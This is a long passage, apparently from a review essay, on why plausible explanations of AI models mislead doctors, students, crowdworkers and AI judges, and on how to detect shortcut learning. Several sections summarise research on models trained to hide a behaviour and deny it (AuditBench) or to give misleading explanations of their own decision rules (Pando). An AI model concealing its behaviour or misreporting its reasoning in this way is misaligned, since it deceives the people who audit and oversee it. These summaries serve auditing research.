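An explanation can leave out race and still imitate such a model closely by using correlated features, such as a zip code, much as image brightness could stand in for the hospital tag. If the features match perfectly, the explanation's fidelity can be 100%. For features that match less exactly, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation still exists if

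$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\le\epsilon_+$$

$L(E,B)$ is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation $E$ disagrees with the model $B$. The term $\epsilon_R$ is the share in which $B$ disagrees with the best substitute model that uses the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost in explaining that substitute under the same restriction, and $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement a user would tolerate. If the three quantities on the left are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the left side is 5.5%. A user who tolerates 6% disagreement could then receive a misleading explanation.

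Lakkaraju and Bastani produced the explanations by adapting a method that summarises a model as a set of rules. They could exclude chosen features from the rules and favour rules that mentioned others. Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Desired features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
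|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing explanation 3 as after seeing the model itself. They do not give the group sizes, but the ratio would be 9.8 if 8 of 9 students trusted the model after seeing explanation 3 and 1 of 11 did after seeing the model. With those counts, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand experiments. The ratio is fragile, though, since one more student trusting the model in the group that saw it would have halved the ratio to 4.9.

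The students used their prior knowledge sensibly. Nearly all of them rejected the model when they saw race and gender, even if the desired features appeared too, and their written reasons mostly concerned those two features. Hiding race and gender accounts for most of the rise in trust. The difference between 70% and 88% amounts to a student or two. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not prevent the effect.

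They built the misleading explanations on purpose, but someone using agreement scores could choose one by accident. Explanation 3 would score highest because it best fits the students' expectations. Someone choosing by fidelity would have picked explanation 2, which reveals the problem, but its fidelity is only 0.7 percentage points higher.

The other six students could use several explanations to question the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to show that this kind of questioning is a remedy, but it makes sense that asking about race would reveal what a general summary left out.

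### Doctors' ratings and their decisions

The students never saw the model's decisions on particular defendants, but *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examines trust in single predictions. It uses data from an earlier study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans. They graded each brain tumour as high or low on their own, then saw an AI model's grade with a heat map and gave a final answer. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

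The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that matched the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. The paper treats this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept an answer.

Causation could also run the other way, because a neurosurgeon who has already decided that a tumour is high grade may rate a map more generously when it comes with the same verdict. With only two grades to choose from, a doctor who ignored the AI entirely would also match it often, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's causal analysis still finds an effect after adjusting for how easy each scan was, but it does not adjust for the doctor's first opinion of the scan, which could affect both the rating and the final decision. A more informative analysis would take only the cases where the doctor first disagreed with the AI and check whether a higher rating went with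 a change of mind. An experiment that showed different maps with the same answer would be better still.

The maps did little to improve accuracy. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's grade, and 88.5% with both the grade and the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

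### Belief bias

People tend to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, even when the task is to check its logic. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. Suppose someone argues that birds are animals and animals cannot fly, so birds cannot fly, and then makes the same argument about cats. Both conclusions follow from their premises, but people more often call the argument about birds invalid, because they know that birds fly. Time pressure strengthens the bias, which is a concern for studies that use crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast.

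Belief bias can distort a common test of explanations, in which people predict what a model will answer. If the model usually answers as a person would, participants can do well by answering the question themselves. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* therefore ran the test with two reading-comprehension models, one trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and the other trained to find the question's last word in the passage and give it as the answer. When asked when the Latin form of "Norman" was first recorded, the second model answered "recorded".

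Participants saw each passage with the ten highest-scoring words highlighted, predicted the model's answer, and then saw it. The table gives the share of answers they predicted correctly, excluding each person's first 15 examples.

| Model | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Odd | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Without highlights, people faced with the odd model gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They kept doing this even though they saw the model's actual answer after every example. Both explainers helped them a great deal. Integrated gradients helped more than the other explainer with the good model but less with the odd one, where the gap of 0.11 was statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the good model would therefore have chosen the explainer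 that helped less with the odd one.

The choice of explainer also mattered in the paper's other experiment, in which people picked the better of two models. When one was the odd model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the researchers replaced the odd model with a mediocre one, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing, but only to 85% with plain gradients. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in that comparison complained about irrelevant words. The paper leaves open whether those words described the model more accurately. If they did, an engineer might have made better use of them than the crowdworkers did.

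### When a person and a model together beat both

A doctor with an AI adviser should ideally do better than either would alone. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves that this cannot happen if the plausibility of the explanations is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's. Suppose she accepts a share $p$ of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are right, and otherwise uses her own. Then

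$$\text{team accuracy}=pa+(1-p)h\le\max(a,h)$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the person is right 75% of the time and she accepts 80% of its answers, the team is right 83% of the time. More plausible explanations might persuade her to accept every answer. That would raise the team's accuracy to 85%, but she would no longer be contributing anything.

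The derivation also assumes that whether a doctor accepts the AI's answer is unrelated to whether she would have been right on her own. Suppose she knows the answer in half of her cases and guesses between two diagnoses in the other half, so she is right 75% of the time, while the AI is right 85% of the time. If she takes the AI's answer only when she is unsure, the team is right in $0.5+0.5\times0.85=92.5\%$ of cases, even though she accepts the AI's right and wrong answers at the same rate. But this gain comes from knowing when she is unsure, and she would get it without any explanation.

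For an explanation to add something, it has to help her accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts and $w$ the share of its wrong answers. If her errors are independent of the AI's,

$$\text{team accuracy}=ar+\big[a(1-r)+(1-a)(1-w)\big]h$$

With $r=0.95$ and $w=0.40$, this gives $0.8075+0.1325\times0.75$, or about 91%. The gain over the AI alone is

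$$(1-a)(1-w)h-a(1-r)(1-h)$$

The first term is the share of cases in which she rejects the AI's mistake and corrects it (6.75% here), and the second is the share in which she rejects the AI's right answer and replaces it with a mistake (1.06%). The same acceptance rates do not help every pair. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the person 55%, the team would be right 94.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

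If more plausible explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 95% to 99% and of wrong answers from 40% to 80%, team accuracy in the original example falls from 91% to 87%. Whether plausibility helps therefore depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The earlier comparison of 16 explainers on brain scans suggests that it did so poorly there.

The paper also argues that plausible explanations of wrong answers eventually damage trust in the whole system, because users who discover the errors find its behaviour unpredictable. The argument draws on theories of trust between people. The neurosurgeon data cover only decisions on individual scans, so they cannot test this claim.

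### Trials with models that make mistakes

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model and reject its answers. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to receive AI predictions with or without explanatory heat maps. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

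| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the heat maps reduced the drop in accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit therefore remains possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

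An implausible explanation can still fail to warn users that a model is biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant evidence such as low bone density. Those maps should have looked odd to a clinician, so plausibility does not explain this failure. Jabbour says in the same account that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A clinician who has not been told to look for age bias may not infer from a bright patch over a bone that the model is using age.

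*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding the AI's inaccurate predictions as another way to reduce automation bias. Clinicians who saw those predictions made worse treatment decisions than clinicians working alone. Withholding the predictions partly reversed this decline, but clinicians then left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated. The effect appeared in clinicians new to AI but not in those with experience of it.

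Language models can give doctors reasons in prose, which is easier to read than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis.

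Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors by the model, GPT-4, but their figures on wrong advice give this little support. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice to follow. Their advantage remained in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. But it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, which also removed many of the informative cases.

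The list of diagnoses did worst. Radiologists followed its first entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where that entry was wrong, even though the list gave four alternatives.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, an assistant that answers medical questions and cites its sources. A citation is evidence for an answer and does not explain how the model reached it, but judging whether a source supports an answer is much like judging whether an explanation is plausible. The 46 physicians, all in dermatology, first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated how well the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the support separately from whether CORA's answer was right.

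| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Giving weight to the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But support was not randomly assigned, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably.

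Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. They had some ability to tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, but not enough to outperform it.

An explanation may also come too late to change users' decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation when the prediction was wrong, and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when the prediction was correct. This analysis covers only 27 people and 206 trials, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

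Experience seems to protect users somewhat from following wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced primary care physicians better resisted its wrong advice. Less experienced clinicians may also have the most to gain from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which they benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

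The same paper describes a study in which the type of explanation changed radiologists' accuracy and their readiness to take advice, largely without their noticing. Asking users whether an explanation influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they decide.

### AI judges

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and those answers often come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations affect the grades. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an added explanation supporting the answer. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

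| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. To separate leniency from the ability to tell the two apart, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. If $C$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, $I$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

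$$d'=z(C)-z(I),\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[z(C)+z(I)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means greater willingness to accept. Applying the formulas to the average rates in the table gives a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination.

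Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on this set, where about half of the answers were wrong, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. If 80% of the answers had been wrong, the same rejection rates would have lowered accuracy from 49% to 41%. A developer who uses such judgments to grade a weak model could seriously overestimate it.

The judges responded to what the explanations said. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter. The 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than a plain justification, and explanations with more persuasive language were no more effective.

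Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a separate dataset. Explanations increased leniency most in the open models, which had between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Warning the models to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

### Explanations that helped people reject wrong answers

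Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites work suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer less work than accepting it blindly. A heat map over a tumour gives a doctor little new to check, because she can already see the tumour, whereas a sentence from an encyclopaedia may contain a fact she did not know.

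González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested explanations of the second kind. A system answered factual questions from Wikipedia, and participants decided whether to accept each answer. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The system was right half the time. Some participants saw or heard either the passage containing the answer or only the sentence containing it. Everyone in the table also received the system's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy more closely.

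| What people received | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| One sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| One sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| Whole passage, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

These explanations improved discrimination, because people also accepted more of the right answers. The format also affected people's decisions. When they heard the whole passage instead of reading it, they decided correctly 70.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than with confidence alone. Most participants were unaware of these differences, and at least 80% in every group that received confidence or an explanation called the information helpful.

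González and colleagues removed questions where the system was right but its passage failed to justify the answer, which favoured the explanations. In the remaining questions, a passage that did not support the answer reliably signalled a mistake. A team needs this link between plausibility and correctness, but in ordinary use the link would be weaker and the benefit of explanations probably smaller.

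Even so, plausible passages misled people. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. The sentence does not mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer. González and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of the remaining errors to passages like this one, which sounded right for the topic but did not answer the question.

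## What the criterion does to finding faults in models

An engineer who wants to know whether the bone-age model uses the hospital tag needs an explainer that marks the tag when the model uses it. If she chooses explainers by their agreement with the radiologist's outlines, she may discard the one she needs. For the earlier model that uses the tag on 40% of images, an explainer that always marks the bones will score higher than a completely faithful one. If the model always used the bones, the two would score the same. The scores therefore differ only when the model has a fault, and then the explainer that misses the fault scores higher.

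She still needs prior knowledge to recognise that a tag is a bad reason, but she should use that knowledge to judge the model once she has a faithful explanation.

### Wolves in the snow

In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labeled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

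They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had labeled eight photographs correctly and mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
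|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These explanations helped the students because they marked something other than the animal. They would have had very low agreement scores for the same reason, since anyone marking the evidence for "wolf" would have outlined the animal.

The experiment made the fault fairly easy to find. Snow is easy to see and name, both mistakes suggested that the model relied on it, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

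In another of their experiments, people with no machine learning training read explanations of a text classifier and deleted words they thought were irrelevant to the topic. There were three rounds, with different people in each. About 11 minutes of work in total produced a classifier that did much better on a separate religion dataset, which none of them had seen. Here too, people used prior knowledge to correct the model, and nobody adjusted the explainer to suit them.

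### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from figures in publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), and says it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

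The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted external images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. Such a map could easily get an acceptable agreement score. For example, if the score were the share of attribution inside the lungs, a map with 80% there and 5% on a marker would score a respectable 0.80.

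DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images.

| Change to the image | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million |
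| Shoulders in a negative image moved up | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

They compared each change with 1,000 changes that used random patches of the same size. Their formula for the empirical p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of the $n$ random changes that had a larger effect. The reported p-values imply that no random change had a larger effect than the first change, and that four had a larger effect than each of the others. These figures come from individual images, but they show that the markers and shoulders could have a large effect.

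DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. But their own investigation relied on more than saliency maps. They already suspected the data, had seen performance fall at other hospitals, and knew of earlier work in which networks used text on radiographs. The maps helped them choose what to alter, and the alterations gave much stronger evidence than the maps did.

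A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks specialised in detecting particular shortcuts. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

### When nobody knows what to look for

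In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the engineer does not suspect. They planted three signals: the "MGH" hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class in a set of hand radiographs, knee radiographs or dog photographs.

Their test of adding a signal and counting the changed answers gives each model a *spurious score*. For a signal linked to class $j$, this is

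$$P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal}\mid\text{answer is not } j \text{ without it})$$

The cut-offs, above 0.85 for a faulty model and below 0.1 for a normal one, give clear cases for research, but a hospital should still worry about a model that scores between them, such as 0.4.

Their three main measures compare pairs of saliency maps using the structural similarity index, SSIM:

- The *known-signal* measure (K-SSD) compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
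- The *cause-for-concern* measure (CCM) compares the faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged image. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's map would look normal.
- The *false-alarm* measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model would appear to use the tag too. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

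They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the bone-age results. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
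| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four explainers could mark the tag when the researchers knew to test a tagged image, and results for the stripes were similar. The maps were poor at showing reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew about it. However, an appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

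An engineer using these maps could miss the shortcut because none of the images she inspects has a tag. Even a perfectly faithful map cannot mark a tag that isn't there. If 2% of images have a tag and she inspects 30 at random, she has a 55% chance of seeing no tags. She would need to inspect about 150 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that maps of untagged images do not reveal the fault. Guided backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 supports this. The other three explainers score only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps looked different from the normal model's. But an engineer usually has only one model, and she may see nothing wrong without a normal one for comparison. The measure also doesn't compare two normal models, so some of the difference could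 come from ordinary variation between networks.

She could also report a shortcut that the model doesn't use. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal tag-only map was 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for faulty ones, so a bright patch on the tag was not evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag but also had the highest false-alarm values. It tends to mark edges, and a printed tag has many of them.

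False alarms matter most when the model uses few of the suspected features. Suppose it uses one in ten, and the explainer marks 80% of those and 50% of the rest. Then only 15% of the marked features are real shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only for the six groups of hand bones that radiologists inspect, they could not distinguish faulty models from normal ones.

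*Training point ranking* finds the training images that most affect the model's error on a test image. A common check is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, as people would expect. Faulty models did better on this check. A model that uses the tag may well treat tagged pre-puberty images as alike, and this fault would make its ranking look sensible.

### The experiment with 200 people

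To see how people would interpret the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners. The team told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed, or "blinded". The table shows the median ratings.

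| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Faulty model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blinded participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Informed participants rejected them only with concept activation.

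All three explanation methods lowered the blinded median rating for faulty models from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Training point ranking also lowered the rating of normal models, so it mostly made people more doubtful of models in general. SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered only the rating of faulty models. That is a useful warning, but a middle rating would not necessarily keep a faulty model out of use.

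### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain more evidence of a shortcut than people notice. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. The ranges below cover the three signals on two image collections.

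| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Surprisingly, the classifier was still at least 98% accurate with integrated gradients on 3dshapes images that neither contained the planted signal nor belonged to the class it marked, although the maps had no obvious sign that a person could use. A made-up "ideal" explainer, which marked the signal wherever the faulty model relied on it, gave only 49% accuracy on the same kind of image in a simpler test. The real maps must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because learning the shortcut had changed how the networks processed every image.

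Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the 2022 measures. In their simpler test, the known-signal measure gave 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found SSIM values near zero between random images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps.

This reply shows that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut people miss. But the classifier learned from 140 models whose faults the researchers already knew, and each test used the same signal as the training. An engineer with a single radiograph model and an unknown fault has no such training set. An agreement score would not help her use this evidence either, because it measures only how well a map matches the regions people chose.

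### Newer tests on images and language models

An odd-looking saliency map might still warn a doctor that a particular answer is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), using two networks trained at a US hospital. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. They treated a map as more plausible the more strongly its attribution concentrated on the chest.

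For the convolutional network's positive findings, the researchers calculated how well this measure of plausibility separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.685. When the researchers fitted an error detector at the training hospital, adding plausibility to confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding plausibility made the detector worse because the relation between plausibility and correctness had reversed.

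The two networks' maps had passed a weight-randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But the measure counts the whole chest as plausible, so it can miss a network that uses the lungs but classifies them wrongly, or one that relies on a shortcut inside the chest. Chapagai and colleagues give good reason not to use this measure to flag faulty networks, but their result does not rule out finer checks for a particular shortcut.

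In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by random rules. Each rule used one to four of ten fields, such as a risk estimate or whether logging was on. They trained some models to explain their true rule, some to explain a false rule based on other fields, and some to give no explanation. An investigator built from language models saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows its accuracy with different kinds of extra information.

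| Extra information | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

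The models' own explanations helped the investigator most when they were faithful. Misleading explanations left it slightly worse off than no explanation, though the difference is within the margin of error. The investigator could not have used plausibility to detect the misleading explanations, because the true rules were random and so no more likely to sound sensible than the false ones.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why some tools failed. The *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions, gave scores that depended mostly on which field it was reading and hardly at all on whether the rule used that field. Gradient-based scores depended much more on the rule, but the gains were modest. A simple vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples did about as well as plain gradients.

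Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an investigator agent the harder task of identifying a hidden behaviour in 56 language models trained not to admit to it. Tools that tried many varied prompts helped most. Tools that read the models' internal activations helped the investigation on some models and hindered it on others. Some tools found relevant evidence but did not improve the investigation, because the agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

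Planted faults may differ from those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the target model, and that success on planted behaviours may not carry over.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an auditor that could change the inputs itself. They trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some faults lowered the predicted risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each faulty copy three times, along with eight clean models. It could submit any patient data and see the prediction, but could not see inside the models.

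GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, usually listing it first. The three failures were all on one model with the smallest reversed effect. The prompt had told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report, and a script written to look for the three kinds of fault found all 24, so the result does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind.

False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described problems that the program could not find in the model at all. The auditor also listed more problems for clean models (17.3 on average) than for faulty ones (10.0). Its reports are therefore useful as suspicions to test by querying the model again.

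### Checking the radiograph model

The engineer can begin the same way, by listing what the bone-age model might use besides the bones, such as the tag, the background, the position of the hand, and the image's brightness and sharpness. A saliency map may add to the list, but so may the records of where each image came from and how the hospital processed it.

She then needs images with and without each feature. For the tag, she can take 200 untagged radiographs that the model does not classify as pre-puberty and add the tag to a copy of each. She also makes a control copy of each with a random patch of the same size, in case any pasted object changes the model's output.

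Next, she runs the explainer on each set and compares the maps. She should explain the "pre-puberty" output, because the tag may indicate that class. If a bright patch appears in the maps for images with the tag but not in those for images with the random patch, she has more reason to suspect the tag. If no bright patch appears, she should not rule out a fault in the model.

Maps of single images are less useful for brightness or other features with no clear location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) instead compares rankings of image regions averaged across a dataset. For this model, the engineer would train one network to identify the hospital and another to estimate age from data balanced across hospitals. If the original model's rankings are closer to the hospital network's than the balanced network's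 are, the original model may be using a hospital shortcut. This method can work even when people cannot see the feature, but Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and the engineer must already suspect that the hospital matters.

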